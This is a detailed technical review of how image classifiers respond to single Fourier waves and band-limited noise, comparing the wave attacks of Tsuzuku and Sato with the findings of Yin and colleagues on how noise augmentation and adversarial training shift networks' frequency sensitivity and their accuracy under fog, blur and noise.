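The comparison with noise slightly favours the wave. If the noise is uniform within the limit, its l2 norm is nearly a fifth smaller than the wave's. The wave is also the best of about a thousand candidates, while the noise was not selected for its effect. But random noise patterns with this many pixels all have much the same effect, so picking the best of a thousand would make little difference. Neither advantage could explain a tenfold difference.

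Some results in the table are hard to interpret. The MNIST WideResNet changed more than half of its predictions under noise alone, so its 90% fool ratio is weak evidence that it is especially sensitive to waves. The SVHN VGG never changed a prediction, which could mean either that it is remarkably robust or that it failed to train and gave every image the same label.

Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the lower fool ratios of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling. This explanation is weak, because VGG networks use max-pooling too, and on CIFAR-10 the VGG was more sensitive than either.

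On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato took on the harder task of finding a single wave to use on all images and four networks. They averaged the four networks' heat maps and took the frequency with the highest mean. With a limit of 10/255, this wave changed 35 to 50% of predictions, and with 20/255 it changed 62 to 76%. Because they chose the wave using the same four networks, the results don't show how well it would work on others.

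### Comparison with perturbations found by optimisation

The attack is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes the predicted label of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such patterns by optimisation in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the labels of a target share of the images.

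With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10/255, patterns made for a particular ImageNet network changed 78 to 94% of its predictions on new images. The same patterns changed 39 to 74% of predictions on other networks. Tsuzuku and Sato tested both the single wave and the best available pattern of this kind on each of their own networks. The table gives the fool ratios in per cent.

| Disturbance | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
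|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signed wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Optimised pattern, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Signed wave, 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

The signed wave replaces the smooth stripes with hard-edged ones that change every pixel by the full amount allowed. This doubles the energy under the same limit, which may be why the signed wave does better in most cases, although it also adds other frequencies.

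Tsuzuku and Sato call the single wave comparable to the optimised patterns. It is somewhat weaker, by 11 to 19 points in its smooth form, and far weaker than a pattern optimised for the network under attack. Still, a wave specified by two numbers has most of the effect of a pattern that took thousands of images and full access to some network's weights to produce. Tsuzuku and Sato also took the Fourier transforms of six optimised patterns and found the energy concentrated at low and middle frequencies, roughly where their ImageNet heat maps were brightest. Because the optimisation was free to use any pattern, this is good evidence that sensitivity to waves is part of why universal perturbations work.

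Other simple patterns also have this property. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that Perlin noise, a cloudy texture from computer graphics with only a few adjustable settings, consistently caused errors on 70% or more of validation images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used a method closer to the circulant argument in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. They approximated a hidden layer of a trained network by a linear map around each of 64 images and computed the direction that disturbs the layer most. The resulting patterns fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images. Unlike Tsuzuku and Sato's proof, this method includes the effect of the ReLUs near those images, but it requires access to the network.

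### Middle frequencies and neighbouring waves

Tsuzuku and Sato judged by eye from the heat maps that the ImageNet networks were most sensitive at middle frequencies and relatively robust at high ones. They gave no numerical boundaries. Sensitivity fell towards high frequencies even though a test at equal norms should, if anything, exaggerate it there. They also examined a one-step attack that uses the gradient to build a separate perturbation for each image. On the small-image datasets, the energy of these perturbations lay mostly in the sensitive regions of each network's heat map, which were not always at high frequencies. They concluded that it is a myth that adversarial perturbations are necessarily high-frequency.

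The waves a network is sensitive to come in patches of similar frequency because its filters are small. The linear argument alone doesn't explain these patches, since it allows every frequency its own gain. A filter three pixels wide has only three weights, so its gain can't change sharply from one frequency to the next. On a row of 32 pixels, the gain of the edge filter (−1, 2, −1) changes by at most about 0.4 between neighboring frequencies, a tenth of its maximum. Tsuzuku and Sato checked this in two dimensions by training 3-by-3 convolutional layers on 32-by-32 inputs to give the strongest possible output for one chosen wave, such as (8, 8) or (12, 12). The layers also gave strong outputs for waves of similar frequency. Stacking layers can sharpen the peaks because the gains multiply, so this smoothness may be weaker in very deep networks.

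Patches make the attack easier, since an attacker can test a few scattered frequencies and then search near the best one. A network with patches also has many weak directions. In Tsuzuku and Sato's version of the test, the two mirror cells contain the same stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so all 1,024 cells of a CIFAR map represent directions at right angles to one another. Hundreds of these directions had high fool ratios.

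### Is the architecture the cause?

In one of two relevant control experiments, Tsuzuku and Sato changed single pixels by the largest possible amount instead of adding waves, and the fool ratio was almost zero throughout. This is a reasonably fair comparison on CIFAR-10, where the l2 norm of a single-pixel change is at most 1 per channel, and often less after clipping, compared with 0.9 for the wave. On ImageNet the wave's norm is more than ten times as large, so the control provides little evidence there.

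In the other, they drew heat maps for multilayer perceptrons, networks without sliding filters in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Most of these maps lacked the sensitive patches. That fits the theory, because a perceptron's weight matrix is not circulant and has no built-in connection to waves. But the perceptron had only two hidden layers of 1,000 units, while the deepest of the other networks had dozens of layers. Perceptrons are also poor at recognising photographs, and a network that relies on different and cruder features could be insensitive to waves for that reason alone.

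Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, removed much of this confusion. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with the same number of layers:

- fully connected networks, like the perceptron;
- convolutional networks with the usual small filters;
- convolutional networks with filters as wide as the image;
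- locally connected networks, which have small filters but learn a different one for each position.

The linear versions of most of these networks had almost the same accuracy, about 41%, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them. Ortega Caro and colleagues computed a worst-case perturbation for every test image and took its Fourier transform. The perturbations for networks with small sliding filters had more energy at high frequencies than those for the other networks. Small filters that didn't share weights across positions did not have the same effect, and neither did wide filters with shared weights.

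They also hid a signal for the correct class in a narrow ring of frequencies in both the training and test images. When the signal was at high frequencies, linear networks with three hidden layers of small sliding filters learned to use it and reached 98% accuracy. The locally connected network reached 55%, and the other two stayed near 41%. All the networks could use a low-frequency signal. This is strong evidence that the architecture affects which frequencies a network learns to use, at least in small networks.

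*Absum* (Kanai, Ida and colleagues, 2019) capped the largest gain of each convolutional layer during training. On five small-image datasets, the cap protected networks against the single Fourier attack better than the standard penalties on large weights. A penalty on the sum of each filter's weights, which is the filter's gain at zero frequency, also outperformed the standard penalties and took less computation than the cap. The results support a link between filter gains and sensitivity to waves, though both constraints also change what the network learns.

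A network's response to single waves also depends on the images and the training method. On MNIST, three of Tsuzuku and Sato's four convolutional networks were almost immune to them, and Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between their architectures. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the digits, which have no useful high-frequency content. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang compared VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks by removing bands of frequencies from the test images, and the results varied far more between datasets than between networks. Adversarial training also changes a network's heat map without changing its architecture. Most likely, convolution makes waves an efficient way to disturb a network, while the images and the training method largely determine which waves disturb it.

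## Yin and colleagues: natural, noise-augmented and adversarial training compared

The training method can change a network's response to waves even when the architecture stays the same. Yin and colleagues tested this by mapping the responses of three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained naturally, one with Gaussian data augmentation and one adversarially. They wanted to explain a result from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), in which Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both made networks more accurate on noisy images and many blurred ones, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. Yin and colleagues suspected that frequency explained the difference. Relative to a photograph's own content, noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. If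 so, both methods should make a network more tolerant of high-frequency waves and less tolerant of low-frequency ones.

### The CIFAR-10 maps

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with skip connections and ten times the standard width. The test waves had an l2 norm of 4, and each error rate is an average over 1,000 test images.

The naturally trained network was the most robust of the three at the lowest frequencies. All three maps have a patch of low error in the centre, but the patch is smaller for the noise-augmented and adversarially trained networks. Yin and colleagues call these two networks' weakness at low frequencies "subtle but distinct".

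The order reversed at middle and high frequencies. The naturally trained network was highly sensitive to every wave outside the central patch, while Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced the error. Yin and colleagues show these results as colours and don't give an average for each region.

The improvement is impressive because neither method trains on anything like these waves. The waves are far larger than the training noise in any single direction, and they change some pixels by more than five times the usual limit in adversarial training. Both methods must therefore have changed how the network handles fine detail in general.

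Still, training on noisy images leaves many errors, even when the test noise is of the same kind. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. With that noise, its accuracy was 99.9% on the training images but 77.5% on new ones.

Yin and colleagues do not give the norm or the size limit for their adversarial training. Ford and colleagues used a network that Mądry and colleagues had released, and that network's clean accuracy, 87.3%, matches the figure in Yin and colleagues' results. Yin and colleagues probably used the same network, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. If so, a different group trained it, and it may differ from the other two networks in more than the use of adversarial training.

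### Allowing for errors on clean images

On clean images, the naturally trained network has an accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 93.7% for the network trained with Gaussian augmentation and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network.

The adversarially trained network starts with a higher error rate on unperturbed images, which makes its lower error rate at high frequencies more convincing and its result at the lowest frequencies less so. Suppose a low-frequency wave makes each network misclassify a tenth of the images it would otherwise get right, and corrects none of its errors. The error rates would then be 13.4% for natural training, 15.7% for Gaussian augmentation and 21.5% for adversarial training, although the wave did the same relative damage to each. On a map coloured by error rate, the higher starting error alone would give the adversarially trained network a smaller patch of low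 error.

*PDA* (2019), which proposes its own augmentation method, avoids much of this problem by mapping the change in error rate. Its CIFAR-10 maps also show that a naturally trained network is sensitive to high frequencies and that augmented networks are less so. At low frequencies, the network adversarially trained with PGD was less sensitive than the one trained with Gaussian augmentation. This suggests that some of the adversarially trained network's apparent weakness in Yin and colleagues' map comes from its higher clean error. The Gaussian-augmented network's weakness is harder to explain this way, since its clean error is only 2.6 points above the naturally trained network's.

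### Noise confined to a band of frequencies

Yin and colleagues then replaced the single waves with band-limited noise. For each colour channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, they:

1. drew independent Gaussian noise at every pixel;
2. removed every frequency outside a square region of the spectrum;
3. scaled what was left to an l2 norm of 8.

Yin and colleagues centred the square on zero frequency in one series of tests and on the highest frequency, the one-pixel chequerboard, in the other. They varied the width of the square in both. Because of the scaling, a wider square spreads the same energy over more frequencies.

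Filtered noise complements the heat map, which tests each wave alone and with its crests in a fixed position. The noise mixes many waves at random strengths and positions, and it is much stronger. A norm of 8 corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel change of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, before any clipping.

When the noise was limited to a low-frequency square three cells wide, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of either the network trained with Gaussian augmentation or the adversarially trained one. This square holds the zero-frequency cell and four waves with at most one cycle in each direction, so the noise looks like a tint that varies slowly across the picture. With high-frequency noise, the other two networks were far more accurate than the naturally trained one.

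Differences in clean accuracy partly explain the "less than half" figure. On clean images, the naturally trained network's error rate is already less than a third of the adversarially trained network's and about 59% of the Gaussian-augmented network's. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that low-frequency noise did more damage to the adversarially trained network. Both of the other networks lose much more accuracy under fog than the naturally trained one does, which is better evidence of a real weakness.

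The advantage of natural training also applies to a very narrow range of frequencies. The square covers nine cells of the map, compared with 89 in the low band under the thirds scheme of Krishnamachari and colleagues. If the square grew to cover the whole spectrum, the noise would become ordinary pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training generally help against pixel noise, so the advantage of natural training should disappear at some width in between.

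A wide definition of "low frequency" could hide this advantage. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which uses heat maps to compare networks with most of their weights removed, counts a CIFAR-10 cell as low-frequency if |i| + |j| is at most 8, which gives a region of 145 cells. Natural training could easily have a higher average error than Gaussian augmentation over that region, because the average would include many waves outside natural training's small patch of low error.

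### The ImageNet maps

For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, on the full validation set with perturbations of norm 15.7. They mapped a naturally trained network, one trained with Gaussian noise of up to 0.4, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

The first two maps resembled those for CIFAR-10. The naturally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on the map. Gaussian augmentation reduced errors at the higher frequencies and increased them at the lowest. Clean accuracy was 76.2% for natural training and 74.3% for Gaussian augmentation, a gap that could account for only about two points of any difference at low frequencies.

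Yin and colleagues did not map any adversarially trained ImageNet networks, so they did not test whether their CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training holds for larger photographs. The 2026 paper *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* gives some indirect evidence from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Judging by the spectra of worst-case perturbations, a standard ImageNet transformer depended more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one.

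The phrase "all but the lowest frequencies" is misleading for ImageNet, because the main maps show only the central 63 by 63 cells, about 8% of the spectrum. The finest vertical stripes on these maps have 31 cycles across the image and repeat about every seven pixels, while the full spectrum goes up to 112 cycles, with stripes that repeat every two pixels. The maps therefore omit most of the band usually called high-frequency. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) also concentrates on the lower frequencies for ImageNet, explaining that they are easier to see.

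It is also unclear which ImageNet frequencies to compare with those on the CIFAR-10 map. If we compare cycles per pixel, seven-pixel stripes belong in the low band, since they complete only four to five cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. But if we compare cycles per image, the ImageNet frequency of 31 is nearly twice the CIFAR-10 maximum. Cycles per pixel are probably the better measure for a network's first filters, which are only a few pixels wide. Cycles per image make more sense for parts of an object, such as a wheel, which cover more pixels in a larger picture.

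### Full-spectrum maps and mid-frequency sensitivity

The ImageNet result seems to conflict with Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that networks are most sensitive at middle frequencies and relatively robust at high ones. However, much of what Yin and colleagues call "higher" may be low or middle frequency on Tsuzuku and Sato's maps, which cover the whole spectrum.

The appendix to Yin and colleagues' paper includes full-spectrum maps of two ImageNet networks at a norm of 40. The error rate is at least 95% in a large area around the centre, where the low frequencies are, but not across the whole spectrum. This is what one would expect if the highest frequencies do less harm, and it removes most of the apparent conflict.

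The full maps are less useful for finding the most damaging frequency, because so many waves cause near-total failure. At a norm of 40, a typical wave changes some pixels by 64/255, about three times the limit in Tsuzuku and Sato's test. A full-spectrum map at a norm of 15.7 would be a better test.

The CIFAR-10 map, by contrast, covers the whole spectrum, and the naturally trained network fails even at the highest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato's claim about middle frequencies was based on ImageNet, so this result does not contradict it. The wave in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test also has more than four times the norm of the one in Tsuzuku and Sato's test. A stronger wave can cause errors at frequencies where a weaker one is harmless, which makes the sensitive region look larger.

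The benefit of Gaussian augmentation is less certain on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *PDA* reports that the augmentation brought little improvement at higher frequencies on ImageNet and suggests that stronger noise may be necessary. This result could differ from Yin and colleagues' because of the strength of the training noise, or the size and range of the test waves.

### Large waves as an attack

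Yin and colleagues also used single waves to attack ImageNet networks. At a norm of 24, certain waves cut accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects in the pictures. This norm means a root-mean-square change of about 27/255 and a largest change of about 39/255, so the stripes are easy to see. Yin and colleagues class the waves as content-preserving attacks, which can be visible as long as the subject of the picture stays clear.

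An attacker who makes more queries to find a good frequency can also use weaker waves. Some waves in the main ImageNet maps, with a norm of 15.7, cut accuracy to below 30%. This fits well with Tsuzuku and Sato's attack, in which a slightly weaker wave changed 62 to 76% of predictions.

### Where the difference arises inside the network

A network could become less sensitive to high-frequency waves if its first layer filtered them out, or if later layers reduced their effect on the label. Maps of hidden layers can distinguish these cases because they show how much each wave changes a layer's output.

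Yin and colleagues drew such maps at five depths for all three CIFAR-10 networks, but did not discuss what the maps show about depth. Lopes and colleagues drew similar maps of the first convolutional layer and found that, in a network trained with Gaussian augmentation, this layer responded weakly to high-frequency waves. Its filters also lacked the fine patterns seen in other networks. Gaussian augmentation had turned the layer into a low-pass filter, which passes slow variations and blocks rapid ones.

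To make this effect easier to see, Lopes and colleagues trained the network on noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, ten times the maximum in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They report that the network's predictions became less sensitive to high frequencies at every noise strength, but this doesn't show that the first layer did too. With the milder noise, later layers may account for more of the reduction in sensitivity.

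Their own method, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a square placed at random on each training image, so the network also trains on clean detail elsewhere. The first layer of the resulting network still responded to high-frequency waves, but the waves caused relatively few errors, so later layers must have reduced their effect.

Lopes and colleagues also mapped a network trained with Cutout, which replaces a random square of each image with a plain colour. Its early layers responded to high frequencies, and its predictions remained sensitive to them. Hiding part of each image therefore did not make the network as robust as Patch Gaussian did, which suggests that adding noise inside the square matters.

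On CIFAR-10, the Patch Gaussian network classified 96.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.2% for natural training and 94.1% for Gaussian augmentation. A network can therefore become more robust to high-frequency waves without losing accuracy on clean images. Lopes and colleagues suggest that ordinary Gaussian augmentation lowers accuracy because the first layers discard useful detail.

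These results do not establish where adversarial training has its effect. Its error map is similar to that of Gaussian augmentation, but the Patch Gaussian result shows that networks with similar error maps can process high frequencies quite differently.

### Why noise might shift a network towards low frequencies

Yin and colleagues propose that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training give a network a low-frequency bias, meaning that it stops using much of the high-frequency detail and relies more on the low frequencies. High-frequency waves then affect its predictions less, while low-frequency waves disturb the information it now depends on.

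This explanation requires photographs to contain useful information at both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found support for this when they trained networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy was above 30% with low frequencies alone and above 50% with high frequencies alone, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. The high-frequency detail was so faint that they had to rescale the pixel values to make it visible in print.

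A network can therefore learn to recognise objects from detail that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues argue that natural training does not discourage this, because the detail is just as informative in the clean test images. They compare this with an experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of one added pixel indicated the correct digit. Networks trained on those images did poorly when the pixel was missing.

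Networks trained on filtered images had only high-frequency detail to learn from, so they don't prove that an ordinary network uses it. Lopes and colleagues tested networks on images with only the high frequencies left. The naturally trained network remained fairly accurate, while the one trained with Gaussian augmentation did not. This is evidence that ordinary networks use high-frequency detail, and it directly supports the claim that Gaussian augmentation makes them stop, at least for their stronger noise.

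A calculation shows why noise would have this effect. Suppose we want to recover a clean picture from a noisy copy by multiplying each wave by a fixed number. The best multiplier, known as the Wiener filter, is

$$g(f)=\frac{S(f)^2}{S(f)^2+N^2}$$

where S(f)² is the average energy of the picture's wave at frequency f and N² is the energy of the noise at that frequency. If the picture is much stronger than the noise, g is close to 1 and the wave stays almost unchanged. If the noise is much stronger, g is close to 0 and the filter removes the wave.

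The table gives the best multiplier for a 32-by-32 greyscale picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and whose Fourier amplitudes fall as 1/f. The noise has the same energy at every frequency. The two noise levels are the maximum in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and the maximum in Lopes and colleagues' stronger version. The calculation ignores clipping.

| Cycles across the picture | 1 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
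|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the picture's own wave | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Best multiplier, noise level 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Best multiplier, noise level 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With the milder noise, the filter keeps the low frequencies almost intact and reduces the high ones by up to about half. With the stronger noise, it removes nearly everything except the broadest shapes. A classifier doesn't restore pictures as the filter does, but it faces the same problem, because fine detail is a less reliable clue when noise of similar strength covers it. A reviewer of Yin and colleagues' conference paper called the low-pass interpretation of Gaussian augmentation "not entirely surprising".

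Something similar may happen in adversarial training. Yin and colleagues found that the worst-case perturbations of a naturally trained network were spread about evenly over the spectrum so, like the noise, they were strong at high frequencies relative to the content of a photograph. But adversarial training creates new perturbations as the network changes, and these become more concentrated at low frequencies. The calculation for fixed noise is therefore only a rough guide to adversarial training.

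### How far the maps support the explanation

The maps measure how many errors each wave causes. They give direct evidence that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust at middle and high frequencies, but they don't directly measure which information a network uses to recognise an unaltered photograph.

On images with only high frequencies left, the network trained with Patch Gaussian kept its accuracy about as well as the naturally trained network, so it still used that information. Yet its map showed relatively low error under high-frequency waves. A network can therefore use fine detail and still have low error in the outer part of its map, so the adversarially trained network's map does not by itself prove that this network ignores fine detail.

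The other half of the explanation, that the networks rely more on low frequencies, has weaker support. Greater reliance would make low-frequency waves more harmful, and the maps show this for the lowest frequencies. But a network could also become more fragile there because its class scores are closer together, so a smaller disturbance changes the label. This is plausible because both networks also make more errors on clean images.

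Yin and colleagues forced a low-frequency bias on a network by placing a low-pass filter in front of it. The network became more accurate on noisy and blurred images and less accurate under fog and altered contrast, much like the networks trained with noise. This is good evidence that such a bias is enough to produce the trade-off, but it does not establish that Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training produces it in the same way.

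They also point out that, in the filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. A network can therefore do without much of its high-frequency information, but it has no equally good substitute for the low frequencies. This may be why training on noise greatly improves robustness in the outer part of the map, whereas a network cannot become robust to low-frequency disturbances by ignoring low frequencies.

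More recent work suggests that low-frequency bias explains only a small part of worst-case robustness. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet networks with 30% or 50% of the training images altered. They scrambled the phases of the waves outside a chosen low-frequency range in these images, so only the low frequencies kept their proper arrangement. They then attacked each network with PGD and used the spectrum of the resulting perturbations to estimate which frequencies it relied on.

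The training shifted this estimate strongly towards low frequencies, but robustness to the attack improved only slightly or not at all. Shao and colleagues also examined networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. These networks shifted much less towards low frequencies but gained more robustness. Across those networks and their controls, reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image correlated with robustness (rank correlation 0.87). But when Shao and colleagues imposed a low-frequency bias directly, they did not reproduce most of the robustness gain.

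Shao and colleagues tested worst-case perturbations and did not study adversarial training, so their result does not contradict Yin and colleagues' account of fog and noise. But it does weaken the inference that an adversarially trained network is robust because of its low-frequency bias. The bias may largely be a by-product of other changes that adversarial training makes.

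## Do heat maps predict accuracy under fog, blur and noise?

Any corruption changes a picture by some sum of waves, and in real photographs that sum contains more than one wave. A network should keep most of its accuracy if the sum consists mainly of waves it tolerates. Yin and colleagues tested this idea on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Their test of the heat map is indirect, because they compared accuracy with each corruption's frequency content rather than with the map's cells.

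### The high-frequency share of a corruption

If C(X) is the corrupted version of an image X, the difference C(X) − X is the damage. Yin and colleagues measured how much of its energy is at high frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Here H is a filter that keeps only a square region of the spectrum, 27 cells wide and centred on the one-pixel chequerboard. For each corruption, the share is averaged over all validation images and all five severities.

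The square covers 729 of the 1,024 cells, so "high frequency" is a broad category here that includes every wave with at least three cycles both down and across the image. White noise has a share of about 0.71 before clipping. The share can roughly rank corruptions, but it can't separate middle frequencies from high ones.

Noise has a high share of high-frequency energy, while fog and reduced contrast have low shares. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) sorted the corruptions into three groups by their spectra. The low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The middle group contains blurs, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, and the high-frequency group contains the noises.

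Fog also has some energy at higher frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) showed this by redrawing fog's spectrum on a logarithmic scale. Yin and colleagues had used a linear scale, which hid that energy.

### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues tested six networks: the three from their heat maps, one trained with a low-pass filter in front of it, one trained with a high-pass filter in front of it, and one trained with AutoAugment's mixture of transformations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

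| Test images | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 65 | 88 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 62 | 71 |
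| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |

For each network, they plotted the change in accuracy relative to natural training against the high-frequency share of each corruption, and fitted a straight line. Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter all tended to raise accuracy on corruptions with a high share and lower it on those with a low share. For example, accuracy rose on shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in dim light, but fell on fog.

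Heat maps predict accuracy under blur less well. Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered it on motion blur by almost 4. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels at random, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that it behaves more like noise than like blur for several augmentation methods. Heat maps are also an imperfect match for ordinary blur, because they show the effect of adding a wave to an image, whereas blur removes fine detail.

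The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy under the contrast corruption is hard to attribute to frequency, because it trails the naturally trained network by 5 points there but by 9 on clean images. Fog, however, lowers accuracy from its clean level by 6 points for the naturally trained network, 15 for the adversarially trained one and 22 for the Gaussian-augmented one.

Yin and colleagues also quote a much larger drop in accuracy on the contrast corruption, from 85.7% to 55.3%. Those figures come from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which tested other models, and they cover only the highest severity, so they shouldn't be compared with the averages in the table. The naturally trained model's 85.7% at the highest severity is above the 82% average over all severities in Yin and colleagues' own results.

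Better evidence comes from networks with different strengths of adversarial training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the l2 norm of the training perturbation. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| l2 limit in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
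|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 70.6 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every step, even as accuracy on noise and glass blur rises. When training perturbations are limited to 0.1, clean accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than with standard training, but accuracy on fog is 11 points lower, which a general loss of accuracy can't explain. The trade-off that Yin and colleagues described is real, at least on CIFAR-10, and it begins with very small training perturbations.

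Training can improve accuracy on noise without greatly reducing accuracy on fog. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that normalises clean and adversarial images separately inside the network. It raised accuracy on shot noise from 60% to 82% and left accuracy on fog almost unchanged at 88.2%, although accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%. Adding Gaussian noise to only half of the training images, rather than all of them, raised accuracy on fog from 71.5% to 78.7% and slightly improved accuracy on noise.

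Adversarial training has worked less well on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy by less than one point on a hundred-class version of ImageNet-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and altered contrast.

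### Filters as a test of cause

Adversarial training changes many things about a network besides the frequencies it uses. Putting a filter in front of the network isolates the effect of frequency better, since the filter removes chosen frequencies from every image in both training and testing. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter for CIFAR-10 kept about a fifth of the spectrum, a square 15 cells wide containing waves of up to seven cycles in each direction.

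This filter reproduced the losses on fog (8 points) and contrast (13 points), and it improved accuracy on every blur. On glass blur it did better than either Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training. The frequency account predicts good accuracy on blurred images, because blur removes fine detail that the filter already keeps from the network. But on shot noise the filter gained only 7 points, compared with 25 for Gaussian augmentation. Ignoring high frequencies seems to be only part of what a network learns from noisy images, perhaps because noise also contains low frequencies, which the filter lets through.

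The high-pass filter was much milder. It kept a 31-by-31 square of the 32-by-32 grid, centred on the chequerboard, so it removed only waves that are constant horizontally or vertically, including the overall brightness. Accuracy fell on all 15 corruptions, but only by 2 points on fog and 4 on contrast, against 14 on shot noise and 18 on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark.

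On ImageNet-C, a similarly mild high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, although clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog to 40% and on contrast to 35%. These opposite effects on the same two corruptions are the strongest evidence that frequency plays a causal role. Part of the benefit may have a simpler explanation, because the high-pass filter removes the image's average brightness and, with it, any even haze.

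Yin and colleagues applied the ImageNet corruptions in memory instead of using the published JPEG files. This choice greatly affects results at high frequencies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports a test in which an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on severely noisy images in memory but 10% accurate on the JPEG-compressed versions.

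### Training on noise with the frequencies of fog

If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this with "fog noise", a random sum of all the waves:

$$\text{fog noise}=\sum_{i,j}n_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad n_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each weight n is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Its standard deviation σ matches the typical strength of the fog corruption at that frequency, so fog noise has the same average strength as fog at every frequency.

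The resulting network's heat map showed fewer errors under low-frequency waves, as expected, but the network's accuracy on real fog images fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The heat maps failed to predict accuracy here. Fog is a low-frequency corruption, so anyone who compared the two maps at low frequencies would have expected the wrong network to do better. The difference is far too large to be due to sampling error.

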